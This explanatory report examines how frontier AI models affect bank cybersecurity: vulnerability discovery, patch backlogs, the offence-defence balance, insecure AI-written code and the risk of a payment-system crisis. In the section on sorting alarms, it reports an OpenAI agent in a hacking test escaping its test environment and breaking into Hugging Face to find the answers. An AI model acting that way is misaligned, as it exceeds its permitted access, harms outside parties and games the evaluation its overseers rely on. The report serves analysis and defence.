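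Behavioural detection software looks for that last case by comparing typing, hesitation, payment size and recipient with the customer's usual habits. The bank then questions or stops payments that look wrong. Because fraud is rare, even an accurate system flags many honest payments. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, and that the software flags 80% of these and 1% of the rest. It would flag 80 fraudulent payments and 9,999 honest ones, or about 125 honest payments for every fraud caught.

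Customers' AI agents will make these systems less accurate, because an agent does not type or hesitate the way its owner does. If the bank flags every agent, it blocks customers who chose to use one, but if it ignores agents, a thief can use one to avoid detection.

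## What do defenders gain, and can banks patch fast enough?

AI models have made finding software flaws much faster, but fixing a flaw still takes people, testing and a suitable time to install the change. Banks and their suppliers are therefore learning about flaws faster than they can fix them. The models help defenders mainly by finding flaws in their code, writing and checking patches, and sorting alarms during an intrusion.

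### Finding flaws in one's own code

The largest published results come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model was better than human testers at avoiding false alarms.

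Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview. An earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 found less than a tenth as many. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Firefox's monthly security fixes, from all sources, rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Firefox figures are better evidence than the total of 10,000 because they count completed fixes to a program whose code anyone can read. Most of the partners' findings are still secret.

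Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202, they would include almost 3,900 serious flaws.

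One of the flaws, which now has a patch, was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a customer could have visited a fake bank site without seeing anything wrong.

### Writing and checking patches

A model that finds a flaw can also propose a change to the code. Someone has to check that the patch stops the attack and that everything else still works. The model can help with the first check by running its exploit against the patched program. The second check needs tests of every system that depends on the changed code, and an old banking system may not have those tests. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Amit Shah, head of the software company InstaLILY AI, as saying that AI can find a vulnerability in seconds but may not predict what else a fix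 will break.

Companies can still patch quickly when they control the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. It did not report how severe the flaws were or how many of the patches later caused problems.

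### Sorting alarms during an intrusion

During an intrusion, a security team has to pick out the attacker's actions from many harmless ones, and it may have little time. In 2025, criminals took 29 minutes on average to move to a second machine, and the fastest took seconds, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026).

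In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was taking a hacking test without safeguards escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to look for the answers. Crisanto and colleagues report that Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. This greatly speeds up an investigation, but a few hours is still too long to stop an attacker who moves on after 29 minutes.

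To react within minutes, a bank could let software isolate a suspicious machine without waiting for a person, but a false alarm could then shut down a payment server. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, describes this in its note *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) as a choice between giving attackers more time and risking an interruption to services. Adrian and colleagues add that AI defences need good data and careful integration, which many firms lack, and that the AI systems can themselves contain weaknesses.

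Banks can also use AI to catch fraud. At one Glasswing partner bank, which Anthropic did not name, Mythos Preview helped staff detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer after a fraudster took over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls.

### What banks report

Banks have disclosed more about their patching efforts than about the results. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help fix vulnerabilities that Mythos and other AI models had found. The contractors joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff.

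Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, put the third-quarter bill at "a couple hundred million dollars plus". Neely (2026), in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt*, cautions that this sum also covers work on anti-money-laundering systems and could be the one-off cost of clearing an old backlog. Many of the flaws had been in the software for years or decades. If $200 million paid for 4,000 people for three months, the cost would be $50,000 each, which is plausible for skilled technical staff. Labour may therefore account for much more of the bill than the use of AI models.

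Three other banks were vaguer and did not say how many flaws they had found or fixed. In S&P Global (2026), the Dutch bank ING said it was trying to repair flaws sooner after discovering them, and the chief executive of UBS said the issue would need "a lot of investments and resources". JPMorgan's finance chief described the new models as the continuation of a problem the bank had long worked on.

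### Why repair is now the slow step

In open-source software, repair has fallen far behind discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to the volunteers and companies that maintain the projects, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

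In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found these figures suspicious, objecting that almost none of the dangerous flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's own update had already offered some explanations: it was too early to expect most of the patches, maintainers fix some bugs without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs are overloaded. The maintainers' requests for more time support the last explanation. Publishing the details early would help attackers, but until Anthropic releases them, outsiders have to trust most of its counts.

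After a software maker releases a patch, a bank has to find every machine that runs the program, test the patch with the other systems that depend on the program, and get approval for the change. It then has to install the patch at a time when a short interruption would do little harm, and be ready to undo the change if payments fail. AI can speed up the search and the testing, but the bank still has to find a time to interrupt a payment system that runs day and night.

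### The 90-day custom

By custom, a researcher who finds a software flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, to give the maker time to write a patch. If the maker releases a patch sooner, the researcher publishes about 45 days after the patch, to give customers time to install it.

The custom works well if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw during the 90 days, and if attackers need time to write an exploit once the patch is out. AI makes both less likely. An attacker with a similar model may find the flaw independently, and attackers can use the patch to locate it. According to the ESRB, frontier models can reportedly turn a patch into a usable exploit in much less than a day, and the time before attacks become widespread has shrunk from weeks to hours.

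Suppose a bank needs nine days to test and install a patch. If attackers need three weeks to write an exploit, the bank finishes twelve days before they do. If they need only one day, the bank is exposed for eight days, even though it patches just as fast. The ESRB calls such a period an "unpatchable" window.

Changing the wait before a flaw is made public would not solve the problem, because a shorter wait would make more flaws public before a patch exists and a longer one would give attackers more time to find them. A spokesperson for ENISA told S&P Global that current disclosure and patching practices could become "structurally inadequate", but did not propose a replacement. Until a patch is ready, a bank can sometimes switch off the affected feature or restrict who can reach it.

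The trend began before Mythos Preview. Adrian and colleagues show that the time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack has shrunk markedly since 2018. Attackers also exploit a growing share of flaws on or before the day of publication, when even a very fast patching team would be too late.

### The measured backlog

Companies were already falling behind in 2025. Verizon's 2026 report covers breaches up to October 2025. Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches whose entry route was known, up from 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The share of breaches that began with a vulnerability was lower in finance, at 22%.

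Verizon also examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. They fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. But the median organisation also had more listed flaws to fix, 16 instead of 11. Organisations therefore seem to have fixed about four flaws each in both years (38% of 11 and 26% of 16), though this estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share.

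The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the number of cases in these records, each one occurrence of a listed flaw, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median repair still took nine days. In 2025, 35% of cases remained open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. The number of cases open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million over the four years.

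Abbasi concludes that humans cannot patch much faster and that only automated repair can close the gap. The longer record does not fully support this. If 31 million of the original 68.7 million cases (45%) were still open after 28 days, companies were closing a larger share in 2025 than at the start. They were also closing about nine times as many cases, though Qualys sells security software and some of the growth may come from its monitoring more machines. The setback in 2025 is still worrying because it came before the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI.

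### How a backlog grows

A simple queue shows what happens when flaws arrive faster than a team can fix them. If *a* flaws arrive each week and the team can fix *r* of them, the backlog after *t* weeks is

backlog = (*a* − *r*) × *t*

If the team fixes flaws in the order they arrive, a new flaw waits backlog / *r* weeks. The table uses invented numbers for a bank that can fix 100 flaws a week.

| Flaws arriving per week | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a new flaw |
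|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | Less than a week |
| 120 | 520 | 5.2 weeks |
| 200 | 2,600 | 26 weeks |

The backlog also lasts much longer than the surge that caused it. If new flaws fell from 200 to 80 a week, the team could fix only 20 old ones a week and would need another two and a half years to clear all 2,600.

In practice, banks fix the most severe flaws first. Suppose 30 of the 200 flaws found each week are severe. The team fixes all 30 and uses its remaining capacity to fix 70 of the 170 lesser flaws. After 26 weeks, the bank looks safe to anyone who checks only for severe flaws, but 2,600 lesser flaws remain unfixed.

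An attacker may be able to combine two vulnerabilities to take control of a machine, even if neither is critical by itself. One might let an outsider run commands as an ordinary user, and the other might give that user administrator rights.

If a backlog of flaws becomes five times as large, an attacker has about 25 times as many pairs of flaws to combine, because *n* flaws form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A backlog of 520 contains about 135,000 pairs, and a backlog of 2,600 contains about 3.4 million. If one pair in a million is usable, the expected number of usable pairs rises from 0.13 to 3.4. A well-segmented network has fewer usable pairs, because many flaws are on machines that cannot reach each other.

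Searching for combinations of flaws by hand is slow, but the ESRB lists this search among the tasks that attackers can give to frontier models. Defenders can run the same search. Fixing one flaw breaks every combination that depends on it, so a bank should rank each flaw partly by what an attacker could reach by combining it with others.

Ranking also becomes less useful when too many flaws are critical. If 150 critical flaws arrived each week, the bank in the example could not fix them all. The ESRB points out that staff must also assess each flaw separately for the systems it affects, so ranking itself can become a bottleneck.

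The backlog may be less serious than it looks. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). A team that could identify that 1.4% in advance could safely leave most of the rest for later. But some exploitation goes unnoticed, and the share could rise if exploits become easier to write.

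Some organisations try to predict which flaws attackers will use and patch them before CISA adds them to its catalogue. In the Qualys data, companies fixed 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share they fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### Fast patching or stable service

The ESRB describes the options for a bank with more urgent flaws than it can handle. The bank can patch quickly and risk breaking its systems, or test thoroughly and leave known flaws open in the meantime. If it ranks flaws by risk, it leaves the lesser ones open for attackers to combine. It could also switch to a new method, but might then fail to fix severe flaws in time.

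A bad update can do more damage than most attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

Hurried patches may also have caused trouble at American banks. On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase customers had difficulty using their online accounts, and some payments between Chase and other banks were delayed. Chase blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises and said the problem was not "cyber-related" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*).

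Two days later, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to that week's banking outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency had privately given members of Congress the same explanation.

Both accounts could be true, because a patch can introduce a bug. But the Washington Sun relied on anonymous sources, and Chase's statement did not mention a patch. Banks might also prefer to blame urgent security work rather than years of neglected maintenance. Cybersecurity experts quoted by The Straits Times thought rushed patching was probably a major factor in the wider series of outages, though the causes were still unclear. A source at one major bank said the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches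 and still had a lot left to do.

Banks can reduce the conflict between speed and stability by installing a patch on a few machines first and extending it to the rest if nothing breaks. The remaining machines stay exposed while the bank waits. Customers and regulators could give banks more freedom to patch by tolerating more planned interruptions, such as a service closing for two hours on a Sunday night. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, an industry group, argues that planned downtime for patching is a sign of responsible security, not a failure.

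### Has patching improved since the summer?

Software makers are fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Qualys figures in The Straits Times. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against a machine with the latest updates. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so a bank does not have to install 1,200 separate patches, but it must test updates that change much more at once.

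It is less clear whether banks are catching up. Verizon's figures end in October 2025, and Bank of America has published its spending and staffing but not the size of its patching backlog.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini that he expects the number of discoveries to follow a bell curve, falling once companies have fixed the underlying problems. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects more advanced models to keep finding new flaws, according to the Washington Sun report. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the rate of fixes will stay high.

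The evidence so far favours Calvin. Mozilla searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview later found over ten times as many flaws in it, so the first search had missed many. GPT-6 Astra was still finding zero-days in widely used products in the autumn. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so Steinhauer could still be right in the long run if programmers remove flaws faster than they add them.

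### Most break-ins use known weaknesses

Some experts think this attention to new flaws is misplaced. Crisanto and colleagues report that weak authentication and known but unpatched vulnerabilities are still the leading causes of breaches. In the AI-assisted attacks on Mexican government agencies, ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing the network into segments could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. Korean regulators found similar basic problems at banks and other financial firms.

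This is a good argument about priorities, since a bank that has not installed last year's patches gains little from a list of new flaws. But patching quickly is still just as important, because a patch protects a bank only once it is installed. Each new patch turns an unknown flaw into a known one, and if attackers can exploit it within a day, the bank has very little time to install the patch before it could be breached through a known flaw.

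Some defences work even when a patch is late. For this reason, Anthropic recommends requiring more than a password to log in, choosing restrictive default settings and keeping full logs. Dividing the network into segments also gives a bank more time to test a patch.

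## Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

AI probably favours attackers against institutions that are slow to fix their systems, while large banks and software makers can use it to keep pace with attackers or even gain an advantage over them. The outcome depends on how many flaws remain to be found, who has the best models, how quickly banks install patches, and whether new code is safer than old code. The best measurements cover mostly large technology firms, so they provide little evidence about small lenders.

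### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given spending by an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give an exact definition. If *D* is the defender's investment and *A* is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a chosen degree of success, then

balance = *D* / *A*

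If a bank spends $1 million on defence and a gang needs $250,000 to expect one successful break-in, the balance is 4. A higher number means attacking is easier. The number depends on the attacker's goal, since stealing customer records may cost much less than forging payments.

The balance can also change as both sides invest more. Greater capability counts as investment too, because an AI model that finds twice as many flaws for the same price has the same effect as doubling the budget.

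### Why attackers may gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a system with *N* flaws, in which one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker and the defender search separately. A flaw is a zero-day for the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect

zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

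The table shows a system with 10 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Effort the attacker needs for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While each side finds only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more zero-days, which are flaws the defender doesn't know about. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender already knows most of those the attacker discovers. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, since a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

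The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or become harder over time. Overlap helps the defender. If both sides use the same AI model and it finds the same five flaws for each, the attacker is left with no zero-days instead of 2.5. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

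The formula also assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds, which is a poor description of a bank with a patching backlog. If the defender fixes only half of what it finds, the attacker has 3.75 usable flaws when each side finds five, 4.8 when each finds eight, and 5 when each finds all ten. In this example, more searching by both sides eventually hurts the attacker only if the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025.

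### The case for the attacker

A defender must protect every system continuously, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cheaper tools for finding that way in can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI equally fast. If a bank has 100 systems and each has a 1% chance of an exploitable weakness, the chance that at least one system has such a weakness is 63%, assuming the weaknesses are independent. Halving the risk for every system lowers that chance to 39%.

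*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists another common argument for an attacker's advantage, besides the cost and slowness of repairs. An attacker can rerun an unreliable AI agent until it succeeds, but a defender needs reliable tools that do not interrupt the service.

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reviewed how researchers, criminals and companies were using AI at each stage of attack and defence. They concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, partly because defenders rarely used it to assess and repair flaws. They found no work on using AI to install fixes. Companies have since used AI to write thousands of patches, so these findings are partly out of date, but installing patches is still slow.

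The argument that an attacker needs only one way in is strongest for the first break-in. An attacker inside a bank's network still has many steps to complete, and the bank may need to notice only one of them. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that staff act on in time, the attacker completes all ten 35% of the time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that AI-run attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models have improved since then, though GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

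*Cybersecurity AI* also tested the attacker's supposed advantage in live contests, in which AI agents attacked other teams' systems while defending their own. The two sides were nearly equal when the comparison accounted for the need to keep services running. But a contest has no change-approval committee or decades-old payment software, so it probably makes defence look easier than it is at a bank. The paper proposes adding staged patching and conflicts between programs to future tests.

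### The case for the defender

A software maker can read its own source code, knows what the program should do, and can search for flaws before release. An outsider often has to work out the code and its purpose from the finished product. When the maker fixes a flaw, attackers have to find another way into the machines of every customer who installs the fix.

According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the best-known market for software flaws once served attackers, because reliable zero-days were expensive specialist products that governments and brokers bought. AI makes it cheaper for defenders to search entire codebases for flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an early success from July 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers patched it before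 anyone exploited it.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on a larger scale. It compares the flaws published by 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, that had early access to Mythos Preview with those published by 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures and published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. The number of flaws they found themselves rose from about 4 to 32 per organisation per month.

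Mosk found no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers. Public exploit code grew roughly in step with disclosures, while the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change significantly, compared with large firms outside China. The data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Mosk attributes this mainly to the organisations publishing many more flaws that nobody was attacking, so the fall is weak evidence of an advantage for defenders. If the organisations were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days used against their products should eventually fall. That number had not fallen within six months, but with only about four cases a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect.

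Attackers also did not have Mythos Preview during the study, so the results do not show what happens when both sides have equally good models. Mosk found that software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but the finding covers only flaws they had fixed and disclosed, not the thousands of undisclosed discoveries from Project Glasswing. It also does not show when customers installed the patches.

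### Large banks and small lenders

The balance can shift in opposite directions for different institutions. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find two at random. On average, attackers then have 1.6 zero-days, which are flaws the defenders have not found. If AI lets attackers find eight flaws, a large bank that also finds eight still faces 1.6 zero-days, while a small lender that still finds only two faces 6.4, four times as many as before.

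*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) discusses "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software, too few security staff and slow patching. It says the usual scaling argument assumes that defenders will invest when attacks increase, whereas many companies spend more only after an attack succeeds. These companies also lose the protection that a shortage of skilled attackers used to give them.

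Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. The survey covers businesses of every kind, and banks face stricter rules, so it is probably more representative of their smaller suppliers than of the banks.

Small institutions are also at a disadvantage because many security costs are fixed. The ESRB gives software licences, staff and dealings with regulators as examples. A security team that costs $2 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a bank that earns $1 billion, but 10% at a lender that earns $20 million.

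A bank's size is still an imperfect guide to its security. Murphy and Stone note that security spending by companies such as Apple and Google partly protects their customers. A small lender that runs everything on a well-maintained cloud service may therefore be safer than a larger bank with its own ageing systems. A large bank also loses some of its advantage if a supplier with weak security holds its data, as in the Marquis theft, which affected 80 banks and credit unions.

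### Will defenders catch up?

The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the long term, but it gives no dates. It expects the later shift because earlier technologies eventually helped defenders more than attackers, which is weak evidence about AI. Better models alone will not remove the obstacles the ESRB lists for defenders, such as slow suppliers, old systems and required testing. Guo and colleagues also think the balance could tip towards defenders, but only with a coordinated effort that includes safer software design and early access to models.

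Any head start for defenders may be short. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July 2026, three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It did not manage to run its own code in any of the 41 tasks in one test, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20.

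Patching also has to outpace the spread of attacks. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that attracts more attackers the longer it stays open. In its main model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. As a simplified example, suppose the number of attackers using a flaw doubles every week. If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each week, the weekly number of attacks stays the same. If they patch three quarters, it halves each week.

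In that model, the flaws with unusually long delays drive up the average. A bank that patches most machines in nine days could therefore still suffer most of its attacks through the few it leaves unpatched for a year, and its median patching time would not reflect this.

Defenders can block every possible attack only if the supply of flaws is limited. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which studies systems built on language models, proves that under certain conditions a defender can eventually do this for a finite system. If there are infinitely many possible attacks, the defender can eventually block any particular one, but at every moment some other attack remains open. A bank that keeps adding software is closer to the infinite case.

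### How AI-written code could refill the stock

Programmers create new flaws while security teams remove old ones. If defenders remove a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, the stock settles at

stock = new flaws per month / share removed per month

If 100 new flaws appear each month and defenders remove 10% of existing flaws each month, the total settles at 1,000. If AI raises the share removed to 20%, the total falls to 500. But if AI-written code also doubles the number of new flaws to 200 a month, the total returns to 1,000.

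The available studies suggest that careless use of AI adds flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran a scanning tool on code from real programming sessions and found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" changes, where the AI does nearly all the writing. The rate was 0.12 in code people wrote alone and 0.15 in code they wrote with AI. In all three groups, changes introduced more flaws than they fixed. The flaws the scanner found have not been confirmed as ways to break in, and people who vibe-code may be less experienced or work on different kinds of programs.

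The amount of code matters as well as its quality. At those rates, a bank whose programmers write 100,000 lines a month by hand would add 12 flaws a month. If AI let them produce 300,000 lines, they would add 45 if they worked closely with it and 141 if they vibe-coded. Careful review would prevent most of the increase.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 publicly deployed applications built with Claude Code and Lovable, about six each. The total does not show how many flaws human programmers would have left in the same applications. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks and newer, larger models did no better. It also cites research showing that developers trust AI-written code too much and skip important reviews.

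AI coding agents can also spread old flaws into new code. An agent reads the existing program before adding to it, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that it may copy an unsafe pattern it finds there. A flaw in a bank's old payment code could then be repeated in many places, and fixing the original would not fix the copies.

Researchers at Georgia Tech had traced only 74 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). The true number is probably much higher, because published vulnerabilities seldom come with a record of who or what wrote the code.

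AI could also make new code safer. Murphy and Stone cite proposals to have it rewrite programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, and to use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Well-equipped companies could adopt these methods fairly soon, but a small lender that buys an old system would have to wait for its supplier to adopt them.

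### Observations that would tell the positions apart

Several measurements would help to show which side is gaining.

| Measurement | Sign that attackers are gaining | Sign that defenders are gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure to first exploit | Exploits appear before most banks have patched | Most banks patch before exploits appear |
| Zero-days used in attacks | The number rises | The number falls |
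| Breaches per bank | The rate rises at banks of every size | The rate falls at banks of every size |
| New flaws found per dollar in the same old code | The number stays high | The number falls towards zero |

If AI helps large banks but hurts small lenders, the two groups' breach rates should diverge. Researchers comparing those rates would have to allow for large banks' better monitoring, which may lead the banks to detect and report more breaches. The researchers would also need to count thefts from suppliers, which might not appear in any bank's figures.

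The number of flaws found per dollar can mislead about how many remain, because better models make searching cheaper even when few are left. A fairer test would run each new model on the same older version of a program, after removing every known flaw. If several generations of models found almost nothing more, defenders would have good evidence that few flaws remained.

Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws a program contains. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are the same, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, the program contains about 200 (80 / 0.4). The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar AI models that miss the same flaws.

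The time from disclosure to exploitation is hard to measure. Of the flaws in Mosk's data that were published in the launch period, attackers first exploited only five in the 90 days after disclosure, too few to tell whether attackers had become faster.

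## Could an AI-assisted attack cause a financial crisis?

An AI-assisted attack could cause a financial crisis if it stopped a major bank or a shared payment service for days, or corrupted the records of who owns what. No cyberattack has caused a financial crisis so far, and even a very large theft probably wouldn't. AI raises the risk mainly by making it easier to attack many institutions at once, because the financial system handles simultaneous failures much worse than isolated ones.

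### From a broken system to a crisis

Banks pay one another out of reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the central bank. During the day, each bank relies on incoming payments to fund its outgoing ones. Suppose a bank starts the day with $10 billion in reserves, expects $30 billion from a larger bank and owes $35 billion to others. Normally it would end the day with $5 billion. If an attack stops the larger bank from sending payments, the smaller one has only $10 billion to cover the $35 billion it owes.

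The smaller bank can borrow, sell assets or delay its own payments. If it delays them, the banks waiting for its money run short too. Others may then hold back payments as a precaution, which economists call liquidity hoarding. Companies do not receive money they need for wages, trades fail to settle, and worried customers start withdrawing deposits. A bank that has to sell assets quickly to repay depositors can lose enough to become insolvent, even though the attackers stole nothing from it.

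*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) points out that a cyberattack can also slow a run. Customers gain little by rushing to a bank whose systems cannot make payments. But if nobody knows how far the attack has spread, customers may withdraw money from healthy banks instead.

Corrupted records are harder to deal with than an outage. A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but a loan won't help the bank work out which of its balances are correct. Until the bank has rebuilt its records, it cannot safely send large payments, because payments through the main US payment system are final.

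The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused a similar shortage by physically damaging the communications of banks in lower Manhattan. According to Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system*, money sent to closed banks got stuck there. The Federal Reserve made up the shortfall by lending to banks and buying government bonds, and no banking crisis followed.

### A model of the US payment network

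Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, then all at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated how far such a shortage could spread. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day that year, and the five most active banks sent almost half of it.

The researchers assumed that one of those five banks could receive payments for a full day but not send any. They left all other payments unchanged and recalculated each bank's reserves for that evening. A bank counted as impaired if its reserves fell far below their usual level.

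On average, 6% of institutions were impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets outside the attacked bank. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), estimates this share at 31%. The table shows how other assumptions changed the earlier version's results.

| Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attackers choose the worst date for a particular large bank | 38% more impairment than on a date chosen without that knowledge |
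| A provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks fails | Banks with 60% of assets impaired |
| The attack lasts five days | Average shortfall grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |

Liquidity hoarding hardly changed the number of impaired banks, but it stopped a great many payments. The missing payments were worth nearly one day's US GDP according to the paper's introduction, but more than 2.5 times that according to its abstract. The higher figure is probably a bad case and not the average, because according to the published abstract the missing payments "can reach" it.

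These estimates show how far the damage could spread after a successful attack, but not how likely such an attack is. An impaired bank has unusually little cash, but it has not failed, and it could borrow more from the Federal Reserve, which the main scenario leaves out. The danger is greater if missing payments turn into permanent losses, for example through disputed payments or interrupted trades. In that case, the worst-hit 5% of affected banks could face shortfalls of at least 37% of their core capital.

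### What AI adds

According to the ESRB, financial stability has depended on cyberattacks rarely succeeding and rarely happening at the same time. AI could make both more common, because one attacker can run many copies of a model against many institutions.

A flaw that many banks share makes overlapping failures much more likely. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in in a given month. If the risks are independent, the chance that three or more banks suffer one in the same month is about 0.1%. If the whole risk comes from one flaw in software that all 20 use, there is a 1% chance that attackers break into all of them that month. The average number of break-ins is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who looked only at each bank's own risk would see no difference.

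Adrian and colleagues consider this effect of scale the main danger, more than any new type of attack. Attackers can reach many banks through one weakness in a cloud platform, operating system or open-source library. The ESRB adds that a bank may not know about all of its dependencies, since supplier registers can miss companies and components further down the chain.

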